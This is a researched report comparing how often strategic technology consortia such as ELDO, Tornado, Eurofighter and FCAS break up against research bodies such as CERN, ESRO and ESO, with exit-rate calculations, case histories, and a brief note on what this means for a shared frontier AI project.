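# Why strategically valuable technology consortia break up more often than basic-science collaborations

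## What these consortia are and what counts as a fracture

A consortium, in this report, is a project or organisation that several governments pay for and govern together, directly or through their firms. One example is CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics at Geneva, which has operated since 1954. Another was the effort to build a joint fighter aircraft, which France and Germany, two of CERN's twelve founding states (CERN, *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born*), gave up in June 2026. The fighter was part of a project that Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, put at €100 billion. Hallonsten (2012), in *Continuity and Change in the Politics of European Scientific Collaboration*, counts more than a dozen Western European research collaborations in the half-century after CERN's founding. Over the same decades, many of the same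 governments also set out together to build rockets, communications satellites and combat aircraft.

Consortia that build rockets and aircraft have a reputation for breaking up more often than those that run laboratories. One natural explanation is that governments quarrel more over technology with strategic value. Testing it requires more precise definitions of "breaking up" and "strategic" than everyday speech provides.

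### Why governments pool money, and what they give up

The plainest reason to develop aircraft jointly is cost. Most of the cost of designing an aircraft comes before the first one leaves the factory, and it hardly depends on how many are built. In an invented example, a design that costs 10 billion adds 50 million to the price of each aircraft if one country buys 200, but 10 million if five countries buy 1,000 between them. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, made this argument to the House of Commons in July 1967. He wanted countries to organise advanced combat aircraft projects together so that the market would be in reasonable proportion to the spending on research and development (Hansard, 1967).

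His successor, Michael Heseltine, estimated the saving in the 1980s. According to Ritchie (2025), in *Eurofighter Typhoon*, a history for the Royal Air Force's historical branch, Heseltine expected five partners to need 800 to 1,000 fighters between them and reckoned that a purely national design would cost 15 to 20 per cent more. He made this forecast as a minister supporting a project he wanted. Ritchie points out that Heseltine left out the cost of managing the partnership, which involved constant negotiation and several national approval processes instead of one, and that it is hard to say how much of the saving this cancelled out.

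Governments also join to gain knowledge and people, or for reasons of foreign policy, and partners in one project may have quite different motives. For example, seven states set up the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), officially in 1964, to build a heavy rocket for launching satellites. Krige and Russo (1994), in *Reflections on Europe in Space*, trace it to a January 1961 meeting between Harold Macmillan and Charles de Gaulle. De Gaulle wanted access to British rocket technology, some of it American in origin, for France's nuclear force. Macmillan wanted to show that Britain was a good European before it applied to join the Common Market.

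In return, members give up some control, and how much they give up is part of the bargain. At CERN each state has one vote, whatever it pays. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), contributions follow national income and the annual budget passes by a two-thirds majority, so the other members can outvote a state on how much of its money the laboratory spends. Governments learn from one consortium what to refuse in the next. When they founded ESRO, the European Space Research Organisation, in the early 1960s, the British insisted on a spending ceiling for the first eight years and on unanimous votes for each three-year limit within it. Krige and Russo attribute this to British frustration over CERN's rising budgets.

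### Three kinds of fracture, and the near-exit

A consortium fractures when a member withdraws, when the members split into rival projects, or when the joint project ends before it delivers. Britain and Italy left ELDO's rocket project in 1969, according to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info, and France and Germany carried on with most of the funding. A five-nation fighter project split in July 1985, when France left to build its own aircraft, the Rafale, as IRSEM's *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l’Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025) recounts. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain went on to build the Eurofighter. ELDO also ended before it delivered, as its members wound it up in 1973 without having put a satellite into orbit.

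A near-exit is an announced or threatened withdrawal that the member reverses or that its partners avert with concessions. When CERN planned a second laboratory in the 1960s, West Germany and Britain each threatened to leave unless it was built in their own country. Hallonsten also describes the two countries as having temporarily withdrawn. Either way, both stayed after CERN decided in 1970 to build at its existing Geneva site, which was cheaper. A near-exit does not count as a fracture, but it shows that even a long-lived consortium can have serious disputes.

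These categories overlap. In 1967 France withdrew from a swing-wing combat aircraft it was planning with Britain, which ended the project because there were only two partners. A fracture can also leave the wider partnership intact. At the London meeting where the French minister announced the withdrawal, the two governments signed an agreement on the next stage of another joint aircraft, the Jaguar. Krige, for a similar reason, objects to calling ELDO simply a failure. Its members folded it into a new body, the European Space Agency, and France took the lead on a successor rocket, Ariane. ELDO still fractured under the definition above because its joint rocket never did its job, but calling this a fracture is not a judgment on the wider collaboration.

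It is harder to decide when membership begins. Many departures happen early, before the expensive contracts are signed. The 1967 communiqué described the swing-wing aircraft as still under negotiation, and France left the five-nation fighter when the partners had got no further than feasibility studies. Laboratories lose partners at this stage too. Britain signed a memorandum in 2004 to prepare the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Hamburg, then pulled out before signing the convention, citing the cost of its existing facilities. If early departures from aircraft projects count as fractures, this one must count too, or the comparison will favour the laboratories. A state's refusal to join at the outset, as when Sweden and Switzerland turned down ELDO, does not count as a fracture.

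### What members gain, and what they quarrel over

A benefit is excludable if its holders can withhold it from those who do not take part, as with a design, a sale or a military capability. CERN's main product is largely non-excludable because its convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so a physicist in a country that has never funded CERN can read them.

That physicist's country lacks the benefits of membership, which are access to the facility, training, contracts for its firms and a vote. Hallonsten describes experimental time at the leading X-ray and neutron facilities as the most valued commodity in many of the fields that use them. At the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, an X-ray laboratory in Grenoble, the council agreed in the late 1990s to adjust the results of peer review slightly by computer, so that each country's scientists got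 a share of the machine closer to what their government paid. So countries bargain over shares in open science too. But a state loses its membership benefits if it leaves a laboratory, whereas it may keep much of what it has learned from an aircraft project after leaving.

An outside option is what a member could get by leaving. In 1967, after the French withdrawal, Healey considered whether Britain could build alone, find other partners or buy from abroad. France had options too. According to History Today, the French defence minister said that September that the aircraft maker Dassault was developing its own swing-wing aircraft, though he told Healey privately that France would pay only for prototypes. A prototype is a weaker outside option than a production line, but a government that has one can restart the work later.

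Workshare is the division of design and production work among the partners' firms. In ELDO the British built the rocket's first stage, the French the second and the Germans the third, while Italy supplied a test satellite. Fair return, often known by its French name *juste retour*, is the rule that a state's firms should receive contracts in proportion to what the state pays. ESRO measured this with a return coefficient:

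return coefficient = state's share of contracts, by value ÷ state's share of the budget

ESRO's return coefficient was a country's share of contracts divided by its share of the budget, counting only technically interesting contracts. At 0.4, a country that paid 5 per cent of the budget would receive 2 per cent of the contracts. Krige and Russo report that by the mid-1960s France's coefficient was about 2, Italy's about 0.75, and Spain's and Denmark's between 0.3 and 0.4. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. Both were near-exits over industrial returns, although scientists had conceived ESRO as a research body.

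Design authority is the right to take the final technical decisions on a joint product. Dassault wanted it for the Franco-German fighter, according to Air Data News' *Why Europe’s next generation fighter program collapsed after years of negotiations*. Nobody had it at ELDO, where each government placed the contracts for its own part of the rocket and the central secretariat could do little more than check the cost estimates. One eyewitness recalled the stages arriving separately at the launch site in French Guiana in 1971, each with a national team that had written its own monitoring software. The rocket exploded shortly after lift-off. The lack of a design authority may not explain the explosion, but it is hard to see who could have made the teams work together.

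Last, a state concerned with relative gains considers how its gain compares with its partners' gains, as well as how large it is. A state that cares only about its own return accepts a deal worth 5 to itself and 10 to its partner, but one that cares about relative gains may refuse. This motive is difficult to spot from outside. After the 1967 withdrawal, Healey told Parliament that a joint helicopter programme must bring Britain advantages "totally commensurate" with those of France, which could reflect worry about a rival getting ahead or just a wish for value for money.

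### Three things that "strategic" runs together

Krige says space is strategically significant to the governments that paid for it because of its connections with commerce, the military and prestige. Prestige does little to distinguish one consortium from another, since governments wanted it from CERN as well. Consortia differ more clearly in whether their technology has a military use, whether it promises a commercial return, and whether it makes a state less dependent on others.

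| Technology | Military use | Commercial return | National independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | Strong: the same technology serves missiles | Doubtful in the 1960s | Strong for France, weak for Britain |
| Fighter aircraft | Strong | Strong, through exports | Strong for France, weaker for states that also buy American |
| Communications satellites | Some | Strong | Strong, for a European network |
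| Particle physics | None at CERN, by treaty | Weak, mostly contracts for firms | Weak |

The launcher row shows why the three properties need separating. ELDO's first stage was originally Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile, and this military connection led Sweden and Switzerland to refuse to join for fear of compromising their neutrality, though both joined ESRO. The members disagreed about the other two properties. Harold Wilson's government in Britain held that only commercial viability could justify a European rocket, saw none, and preferred to pay the Americans for launches. France, with support from Belgium and Germany, wanted the rocket for the know-how and for autonomy. The French did not believe that the United States would ever reliably launch satellites that competed with its own. Their argument also connects the rows of the table, since a launcher that makes no money may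 still protect a satellite business that does.

Independence, then, depends on both the state and the technology, and this is true of fighters too. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) notes that Britain, Italy and Germany are buying the American F-35. France has Dassault, which had sold about 1,500 Mirage fighters abroad by Heseltine's count in the 1980s. Partners can therefore agree that a project is strategic but mean different things by it. This mismatch, more than the level of strategic value, may be why some projects break up.

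Particle physics scores low across the table, but the atomic bomb had made nuclear physics a priority for every Western government, so CERN's convention barred work for military requirements. National programmes gave way to the joint one as accelerators grew. In space, by contrast, Krige observes that the larger states meant to keep their own programmes and treated European collaboration as an option.

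### The claim to be tested

The claim is that strategic value raises the risk of fracture, other things being equal. It concerns rates, so a single case, such as a durable rocket agency or a broken fighter project, cannot settle it. The natural unit is the member-year, one state's membership for one year. The claim is false if consortia with more of the three properties lose members or collapse no more often per member-year than consortia with fewer. It is also false if they do break up more often but the difference disappears after controlling for cost, legal form and similar factors.

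Those other things were seldom equal. CERN's members could not give notice during the convention's first seven years, and since then a departure takes effect only at the end of the following financial year. ESRO's members could leave freely after eight years. An aircraft project also has a natural end, while a laboratory can keep building new machines. Cost makes the record harder to interpret as well. The official explanation for France's departure in 1967 was purely budgetary, and Healey defended his French counterpart's good faith in Parliament, but History Today describes suspicion in Whitehall that Dassault's interests lay behind it. If the official account is right, that fracture is better evidence about expensive projects than about strategic ones.

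A technology also can't count as strategic just because governments fought over it, or the claim that strategic consortia break up more often would be true by definition. The three properties have to be judged by what the members wanted and what the technology could do when the consortium began.

The answer matters for any plan to have several governments share a frontier AI project (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time), because such a project could have all three properties and the leader in the field might get nearly all the returns. The project's main product would be model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. A departing member with access could copy the weights as a file, so it might lose far less by leaving than it would by leaving a laboratory.

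## Counting exits and collapses under one rule

Comparing break-up rates requires one rule for both laboratories and rocket programmes. In the count below, a state becomes a member when its government first signs an agreement with the others, even one that covers only studies or preparation. Only a withdrawal that took effect counts as an exit, and near-exits are listed in a separate column. Czechoslovakia's membership of CERN ended in 1992 because the country ceased to exist. This does not count as an exit, especially since both successor states joined the following July.

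If a consortium ends before it delivers, the ending is recorded once, under "outcome", however many members it had. Exits and endings need separate columns because exits do not reliably lead to endings. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally lead to an organization's end. In their later policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they add that the risk of it ending does rise when a founding member leaves.

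| Consortium | Members | Years | Exits | Near-exits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | | | | | |
| CERN | 12, later 25 | 1954– | Yugoslavia 1961, Spain 1968 | West Germany and Britain 1960s, Austria 2009 | Running |
| European Southern Observatory | 5, later 16 | 1962– | None | None | Running |
| Joint Institute for Nuclear Research | 11, later up to 19 | 1956– | At least five | Not counted | Running |
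| ESRO | 10 | 1964–75 | None | Spain 1968, Denmark 1970 | Delivered, merged into ESA |
| ITER (borderline) | 4, later 7 | 1992– | United States, late 1990s | Not counted | Under construction |
| **Strategic** | | | | | |
| ELDO | 7 | 1964–73 | Britain and Italy 1969 | Britain 1966 | Ended before delivery |
| Anglo-French swing-wing aircraft | 2 | 1965–67 | France 1967 | None | Ended before delivery |
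| Tornado | 6, later 3 | 1968– | Belgium, Canada, Netherlands, by 1970 | None | Delivered |
| Eurofighter | 5, later 4 | 1983– | France 1985 | Germany 1992 | Delivered |
| FCAS fighter | 3 | 2017–26 | None before the end | None | Ended before delivery |
| Symphonie | 2 | 1967–75 | None | None | Delivered |
| Intelsat | 11, later over 140 | 1964–2001 | None among the founders | None | Delivered, then privatised |

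The Joint Institute, at Dubna near Moscow, was the Soviet bloc's counterpart to CERN. FCAS is the Future Combat Air System, the programme whose fighter France and Germany gave up in 2026. Symphonie was a pair of Franco-German communications satellites, and Intelsat ran a worldwide satellite network.

Several entries are judgment calls. The European Southern Observatory, which operates telescopes in Chile, has kept every member, but Brazil signed an agreement to join in 2010 and never completed its entry, which would count as an exit under a strict reading of the rule. ITER, a fusion reactor in southern France, is an experiment, but its members pay for it in the hope of eventually building power stations. Denmark nearly left ESRO. According to Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency, 1958–1987*, the Danish government gave formal notice at the end of 1970 that it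 would leave the ESRO convention, and had to retract that notice before it could join the communications satellite programme that ESRO's council approved a year later.

The exits column separates the two groups poorly. The research bodies lost at least eight members and the strategic projects lost seven. Tornado lost three of the six countries that started it, yet Apache iX (2022), a consultancy, rates it "(broadly) successful" as a joint development.

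Three of the seven strategic projects ended before they delivered, and none of the five research bodies did, though ITER has yet to deliver. This difference is suggestive, but twelve cases are very few. If three of the twelve had ended early at random, all three would be strategic projects about 16 per cent of the time (35 of the 220 possible combinations).

### Exit rates for CERN and ELDO

A raw count of exits is unfair to bodies that have existed for a long time, because their members have had more years in which to leave. Dividing by member-years corrects for this:

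exit rate = exits ÷ member-years

The dates for CERN come from a timeline of accessions and departures, CERN's *Member states*. Counting to the end of 2025, and taking 1 July where the timeline has only a year, the member-years are:

- eleven founders that never left, from September 1954: 11 × 71.3 = 784
- Yugoslavia, September 1954 to December 1961: 7
- Spain's first membership, January 1961 to December 1968: 8
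- fifteen later memberships, from Austria's in 1959 to Slovenia's in 2025, including Spain's second: 374

Two exits in a total of 1,173 member-years is a rate of 0.17 exits per 100 member-years. A separate list, CERN's *Member States*, has Spain leaving in 1969 and Portugal joining in 1985. Each date differs from the timeline's by a year, but these differences do not change the rounded rate.

ELDO started in February 1964 with seven members, according to EBSCO's *European Space Agency Is Formed*. If it ended at the close of 1973, the five states that stayed contributed 5 × 9.9 = 49.5 member-years. Britain and Italy add 2 × 5.4 = 10.8 if they left in the middle of 1969. Two exits in about 60 member-years is a rate of 3.3 per 100 member-years, roughly twenty times CERN's.

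That ratio is much less solid than it looks. Here is what happens to each rate, per 100 member-years, if the count of exits changes by one:

| | Exits | Member-years | One fewer | As counted | One more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1954–2025 | 2 | 1,173 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| CERN, first ten years | 1 | 126 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| ESRO, 1964–75 | 0 | 112 | – | 0 | 0.9 |
| ELDO, 1964–73 | 2 | 60 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

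A single exit moves ELDO's rate by 1.7 points, which is ten times CERN's entire rate. Australia could count as a third exit, which would bring ELDO's rate to 5.0. It supplied the launch range at Woomera, lost that role when the last rocket flew from French Guiana, and does not appear among the founders of the European Space Agency. Britain and Italy left the rocket project but may have kept their legal membership. If they did, and only legal withdrawals count, ELDO had no exits before its collapse. The definition of an exit also affects CERN's rate, which would double to 0.34 if West Germany and Britain's quarrel over the second laboratory in the 1960s counted as two temporary withdrawals.

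Age matters even more. Both of CERN's exits came in its first fifteen years, and no member has left in the roughly 990 member-years since. ELDO lasted only a decade. In CERN's first ten years, one member left in 126 member-years, a rate of 0.8 per 100, and CERN's rate was the same during the decade in which ELDO existed. On a fair comparison, ELDO's exit rate was therefore about four times CERN's, not twenty. If ELDO and CERN in its first decade had shared the same underlying exit rate, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that at least two of their three exits were from ELDO. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats Britain's and Italy's exits from ELDO as independent, when both happened in the same year and during the same crisis.

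ESRO is arguably the better comparison with ELDO, since it existed in nearly the same years and had six of the same member states. It lost no members in about 112 member-years. But if Denmark had not taken back its notice to leave, ESRO's rate would have been 0.9 per 100 member-years, almost the same as young CERN's.

CERN is not exceptionally stable by the standards of international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 across 534 organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, they report that these took place in 2 per cent of country-years. A country-year is one year of a state's existence, during which it may belong to dozens of organisations. If we assume, for illustration, that the average state belonged to 40 at a time, there would be about 0.05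 withdrawals per 100 member-years, under a third of CERN's rate. Most of those organisations cost their members far less than an accelerator does, so a somewhat higher rate at CERN is unsurprising. The benchmark also excludes the two-country projects in the table, where one exit normally ends the project.

### What researchers have measured

A proper dataset of joint technology projects would be better than twelve hand-picked cases. The closest one for weapons is ARMCOL, which Thiem's *Introducing ARMCOL* describes as covering joint armaments projects between European governments since the 1960s, with variables for the governments and firms involved, the programme and its environment. This is the right kind of data for estimating a break-up rate, but Thiem's abstract describes the projects' records of success only as "highly uneven", without giving a rate. The dataset also includes no laboratories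 for comparison.

Another study by the same researcher, Thiem's (2011) *Conditions of intergovernmental armaments cooperation in Western Europe, 1996–2006*, examined why some of the fifteen EU states of the time joined more armaments cooperation bodies than others. One essential combination of conditions was a wish for shared industrial benefits together with trust in the partners. This is evidence about who joins rather than whether cooperation lasts, since a government that joins eagerly can still be an unreliable partner.

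*International armaments collaboration and the limits of reform* (DeVore, 2014) comes closer to the cases here. DeVore examined the five combat aircraft that European states had undertaken together since the 1950s to assess whether joint projects can deliver the benefits attributed to them. The outcome studied is therefore performance, and a project can perform badly yet hold together for decades. The five aircraft are also all, or nearly all, of the cases that exist. Apache iX, starting in the early 1960s, counts Eurofighter as only the fourth. Four or five aircraft are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

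American studies offer many judgments about joint weapons programmes but seldom give the total number of programmes being judged. Lorell and Lowell (1995), in *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration*, drew on twenty years of case studies at RAND, an American research institute. They concluded that countries had frequently pulled out of joint programmes early, or stayed in with extreme acrimony, because partners needed different performance or wanted the weapon at different times. They acknowledge that the empirical evidence is limited. D'Agostino, in *Transatlantic Cooperative Weapons Development*, writes that joint projects between the United States and its allies had "generally eluded success", but the paper compares only two projects, a cancelled missile warhead and a new air defence system. The United States later decided not to buy the air defence system.

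IRIS (2026), a French research institute, examined the projects launched under PESCO, the European Union's framework for joint defence work, and found that three out of 83 had achieved their objectives in eight years. The other 80 cannot all be counted as failures, because governments launched the projects in waves and many were still in progress. Nor has a project that is late or aimless fractured in the sense used here. But the finding does suggest that joint defence projects commonly carry on without producing much, an outcome that a count of exits and collapses leaves out entirely.

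Governments also cancel weapons they develop alone. Of 312 major American programmes that reached full-scale development between 1965 and 2009, the Pentagon cancelled 58, or about 19 per cent. It cancelled 26 per cent of the programmes that several armed services shared and about 17 per cent of those that a single service managed. So some of the collapses in the table would probably have happened with one country in charge, and sharing a programme may add risk even when no foreign government is involved.

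### Where the comparison is unfair

The most serious problem is that an aircraft project, unlike a standing laboratory, is most likely to lose partners in its early years. Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands had left Tornado by 1970. France left the five-nation fighter in 1985, a year before the date Apache iX gives for the formal start of Eurofighter and twelve years before the production contract. No partner left either aircraft after production began. A fair test would compare the early years of an aircraft with the early years of an accelerator, and on that test the laboratories look less stable, as CERN's first decade shows.

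Standing bodies also make it possible to come back. About half of the states that leave international organisations return, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Spain rejoined CERN in 1983. The United States left ITER in the late 1990s, during the design phase, and rejoined in 2003, before construction started. None of the states that left the strategic projects in the table rejoined them. This may be because a state returning late to a fighter programme would find the design already settled, which is a simpler explanation than strategic exits being more bitter.

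Selection also makes research collaborations look more durable than they are. In the late 1980s the United States set out to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that would have been far larger than anything at CERN, and looked for other governments to share the cost. Japan was the main hope but never committed the money. Congress cancelled the machine in 1993, after spending about $2 billion. The project never became a consortium, so the table omits it, although it was the worst collapse in the history of particle physics. Including it would bring the endings to one in six for research, against three in seven for strategic projects. The table also omits fighters and rockets that never found partners, but it is hard to know how many there were.

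Choosing famous cases biases the strategic side in the opposite direction. ELDO and FCAS are on the list partly because they failed so conspicuously, while joint projects that worked tend to become ordinary equipment. The Jaguar and Concorde, both Anglo-French, entered service with both partners still involved. Thiem's 2011 article mentions the A400M transport aircraft and the Boxer armoured vehicle among seven projects that a joint European procurement agency was then managing. Both entered service, but only after Italy and Portugal had left the A400M and France and Britain had left the Boxer, which Britain later bought. Adding these four projects lowers the share that ended before delivery from three in seven to three in eleven, but it also adds four exits. Counting forgotten failures would raise the share again, and including D'Agostino's cancelled warhead would make it four in twelve.

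Finally, research bodies lose members for reasons that have little to do with research. China left the Joint Institute in the 1960s after its break with the Soviet Union. Hungary left in the early 1990s, after the collapse of the bloc that had created the institute, and East Germany's membership lapsed when the country ceased to exist. Poland, the Czech Republic and Ukraine ended their memberships after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Excluding East Germany, that makes five exits in seventy years. With between 10 and 19 members at a time, the rate is roughly 0.4 to 0.7 per 100 member-years, several times CERN's long-run figure, though the two laboratories do much the same physics. If two such similar laboratories can differ this much because of who their members were, the gap between CERN and ELDO needs a closer look before it is attributed to the strategic value of rockets.

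In the raw counts, strategic projects probably end before delivery more often than research bodies, perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the time compared with between none and a sixth, although recoding one or two cases would change these shares considerably. There is no good evidence that strategic projects lose members much faster once age is taken into account. CERN and ELDO are still worth comparing in detail because several governments belonged to both at the same time.

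## Comparing CERN with strategic projects run by the same states

During the 1960s Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands belonged to CERN, ESRO and ELDO at the same time. *The history of ELDO. Part 1* (De Maria, 1993) notes that some of them sent the same representatives to both space organisations. ELDO collapsed and the other two did not, so these governments were probably not just too poor or too quarrelsome to run anything together. But a rocket differs from a laboratory in many ways besides its strategic value, and some of those differences could have caused ELDO's collapse by themselves.

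### CERN's bargain

CERN's contributions were based on income, but when ELDO was founded no state's share could exceed 25 per cent (Krige, 1993, *The launch of ELDO*). The money goes into a central fund under the Director General, whose staff place the contracts. Each state has one vote, so a state that pays a fifth of the budget can be outvoted on the budget's size and then see much of the work go to another country's firms.

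Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who helped found both CERN and ESRO, told a British and French delegation in Rome in September 1961 that CERN awarded its contracts competitively and on merit, and that scientists and engineers from all the member countries had worked on the design of the machines from the start. CERN has since relaxed its contract policy slightly, so that a firm from a state that has received little contract money relative to its contribution can sometimes win a contract by matching the lowest bid. CERN still does not guarantee that a state's firms will get back what the state pays in.

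Governments accept these terms partly because CERN does no military work and publishes its findings, so no member has to worry much about what its partners will do with the results. It also helps that an accelerator is one machine in one place, so no government has a national section to hold back or to take with it if it leaves.

In the early 1960s the British Foreign Office, unable to restrain CERN's budgets through its own delegates, proposed that governments bypass the council and agree on a spending ceiling among themselves. Krige and Russo attribute the proposal's failure to an alliance between CERN's managers, who wanted as much money as they could get, and a core of civil servants and senior scientists on the council who guarded their independence from national ministries. The delegates governments had sent to oversee the laboratory had partly come to side with it. ELDO's delegates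 mostly answered to ministries of aviation, finance or foreign affairs, which probably made such loyalty to the organisation less likely.

### The states that left CERN

Yugoslavia left CERN at the end of 1961 and Spain left at the end of 1968, both citing cost. Spain had few particle physicists, so it was paying for experiments that hardly any of its scientists could join. Neither country complained that a partner was taking its technology or that CERN was helping a rival.

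Austria has since come closest to leaving, also because of money. In May 2009 its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would withdraw. The CERN subscription, less than €20 million a year, took up about 70 per cent of Austria's funds for membership of international research bodies, and he wanted to spend the money on other European projects. Physicists protested, and the chancellor, Werner Faymann, overruled him in less than two weeks.

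Russia was an observer at CERN and never a member, so the end of its cooperation agreement in November 2024 does not count as an exit. The members had suspended its observer status after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and later chose not to renew the agreement. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutions had been taking part in CERN's experiments. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute at Dubna. Open science and a ban on military work did not protect Russia's cooperation with CERN from the effects of a war. Still, the members ended it only after a very serious breach, and they were on the same side.

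CERN's current dispute is over its next machine, the Future Circular Collider, which would need a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long. In 2025, CERN estimated that the first stage would cost around 15 billion Swiss francs. Germany is the largest contributor, paying about a fifth of the budget, and an official from its research ministry had already called the plan unaffordable in 2024. CERN's leaders pointed out that China was planning a similar collider, which is an appeal to relative gains in a field with almost no military or commercial value. The members expected to decide in about 2028. If Germany threatened to leave over the collider, that would be further evidence that expense can strain a consortium even when strategic interests are not at stake.

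### The fusion laboratory that CERN did not build

In 1958 CERN came close to taking on fusion research, which had both military and commercial value. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as in a hydrogen bomb, and physicists hoped to control the process in a power station. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had kept their research secret since the early 1950s, but in 1958 they released much of the civilian part. CERN's managers were interested because their big accelerator was due to start in about two years, and they were afraid of losing the engineers who were building it.

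John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the accelerator, held a meeting of European fusion researchers in March. In May he and CERN's director, Cornelis Bakker, worked out a plan with Euratom, the atomic energy community that France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries had just set up. A joint study group would survey the field and recommend Europe's next steps, which might include building a European fusion centre. Most of these states, and some of the scientists, had helped create CERN a few years before.

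At the CERN council on 20 June, the states outside Euratom, led by Britain, refused to approve the plan. The British delegates wanted no more than an informal survey, and John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's main civilian nuclear laboratory, assured the Norwegian representative that he did not favour a joint project either. A week later the council approved a much weaker group that could review the state of the field but could not do research or make binding recommendations. Euratom could only send observers. One British adviser privately conceded that the French and Italians might see his delegation's conduct as sabotage.

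Britain had a lot to protect. It led Western Europe in fusion research, and less than a week after the council's decision it signed an agreement with the United States restoring their cooperation on nuclear weapons. A European laboratory might have obliged it to share expertise with states that Washington trusted less. Britain was also planning a national fusion laboratory, later built at Culham near Oxford, and in August 1959 it picked Adams to run it.

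The study group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959 and advised against a joint laboratory. CERN's senior managers concluded that the organization should stay out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. Adams kept the meetings going informally until 1964 and later described the group as more or less a private club with no offices, officers or funds.

Strategic value may not explain all of this, because fusion was also less well understood than particle physics. At an international conference in Geneva in September 1958, researchers had to admit that progress was much slower than they had claimed. ZETA, the British machine that had made headlines that January, held its hot gas far less well than its builders had first thought. Researchers had several rival designs and did not agree on which was worth building at full size. Adams argued for trying them out in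 parallel, which national laboratories could do themselves. Some Scandinavian physicists also feared that a fusion programme at CERN would take money and staff from its accelerators, and CERN's managers were already thinking about the next accelerator.

National interest, along with Britain's dislike of Euratom as an institution, can explain why Britain and its allies cut down the study group in June. The disappointing scientific news at Geneva cannot, because it came three months later. The advice against a laboratory came after Geneva, however, and disinterested physicists might well have given the same advice. Strategic value probably explains why the states never seriously explored a joint programme in 1958, but it is probably only part of the reason they did not build a laboratory.

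Later events also suggest that the obstacle was not permanent. By 1970 Britain's atomic energy authority had decided that closer collaboration was becoming important, because the next experiments would need very large equipment. Britain joined Euratom's work when it entered the European Community in 1973, and a joint European fusion machine, the Joint European Torus, started up at Culham in 1983. Fusion still promised commercial power stations, but the experiments had become too expensive for one country, and Britain now belonged to the organisation it had once tried to keep out.

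None of this counts as a fracture, but CERN looks so stable partly because its members kept the difficult subjects out of it. If CERN had taken on fusion in 1958, its members would have had something to withhold from one another, and the laboratory might have had more trouble in the 1960s.

### ESRO and ELDO

Space is the better test, because here the governments went ahead with both kinds of project. European scientists at first wanted a single organisation for satellites and launchers, but by the end of 1960 they had decided on two. Krige (1993), in *The early activities of the COPERS* (COPERS was the commission that prepared the way for ESRO), gives their reasons: they feared that a rocket would use up their research money, expected to be able to get American launchers when they needed them, and knew that the military side of rocketry might keep out colleagues from neutral countries. The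 comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the founders divided the work in a way that left ELDO, the launcher organisation, with most of what was likely to cause trouble.

Britain started work in about 1955 on Blue Streak, the missile that became the first stage of ELDO's rocket. Britain meant it to carry a nuclear warhead 1,500 miles and later extended the range to 2,500. It used liquid fuel, stood in a fixed position, and took up to seven minutes to fire, so an enemy could destroy it on the ground. By early 1960 Britain had spent about £60 million and expected to need more than £400 million more to finish the missile and install it in underground silos. The government cancelled it as a weapon that April and looked for partners to help turn it into a satellite launcher.

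France was the most important partner, and its interest was partly military. The French research ministry would not pay for a launcher, so the money had to come from the armed forces. In return, their minister wanted Britain's knowledge of missile guidance and of warheads that survive re-entry. The British Foreign Secretary, alarmed, asked whether Britain and the Americans really wanted France to advance quickly in military rocketry. France dropped the condition on the eve of the first full conference, at Strasbourg in January 1961. West Germany, which a 1954 treaty barred from building its own missiles, saw the project as a way back into rocketry. It also asked whether building an American rocket under licence might be better.

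Britain negotiated from a weak position. It was spending £350,000 a month to keep the Blue Streak teams together, and dropping the project would have embarrassed a prime minister who was about to apply to join the Common Market. Britain had hoped to share the costs on CERN's scale and pay just under 25 per cent. The smaller states refused to pay what that scale required and France offered only 15 per cent, so Britain ended up with nearly 39 per cent. But according to De Maria, about 55 per cent of the first programme's cost was for Blue Streak, and most of that money would be spent in Britain. On those figures, British firms stood to receive roughly 1.4 times Britain's share of the budget.

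Here is how the three organisations compared on paper:

| | CERN | ESRO | ELDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Published physics | Scientific satellites | A satellite launcher |
| Shares of the cost | By national income | By national income | Negotiated, with Britain at nearly 39% |
| Who placed the contracts | The management | The management | Each government, for its own part |
| Limit on total spending | None | Fixed for eight years | An estimate, with a promise to discuss any excess |
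| Who could block the budget | More than a third of the members | More than a third of the members, or any one on three-year limits | More than a third of the members, or any state paying over 15% |

The large states proposed ELDO's voting rule, which required every budget to have the support of two-thirds of the members and of states that together paid 85 per cent of the money. Britain, France and West Germany could each block a budget alone. Belgium and the Netherlands together paid about 5.5 per cent and could not block one.

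ELDO's costs were underestimated from the start. The British began with £35 million for an all-British rocket, then added 50 per cent for contingencies, £6 million for a test satellite, and £12 million because other countries would build the upper stages. They admitted in their own briefing that they had "no valid basis" for the last figure. The total of £70 million, or $196 million, became ELDO's official estimate. By December 1964, ten months after ELDO formally came into being, its council was using an estimate of 339 million accounting units, each worth about a dollar, with a 40 per cent contingency for technical problems. ELDO's budget grew almost fourfold before the organisation closed.

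Blue Streak flew successfully on its own in June 1964 and kept working in test after test. Problems began when the French and German stages flew on top of it. West Germany had started its space effort almost from nothing in 1961, and its stage failed on its first flight in late 1968.

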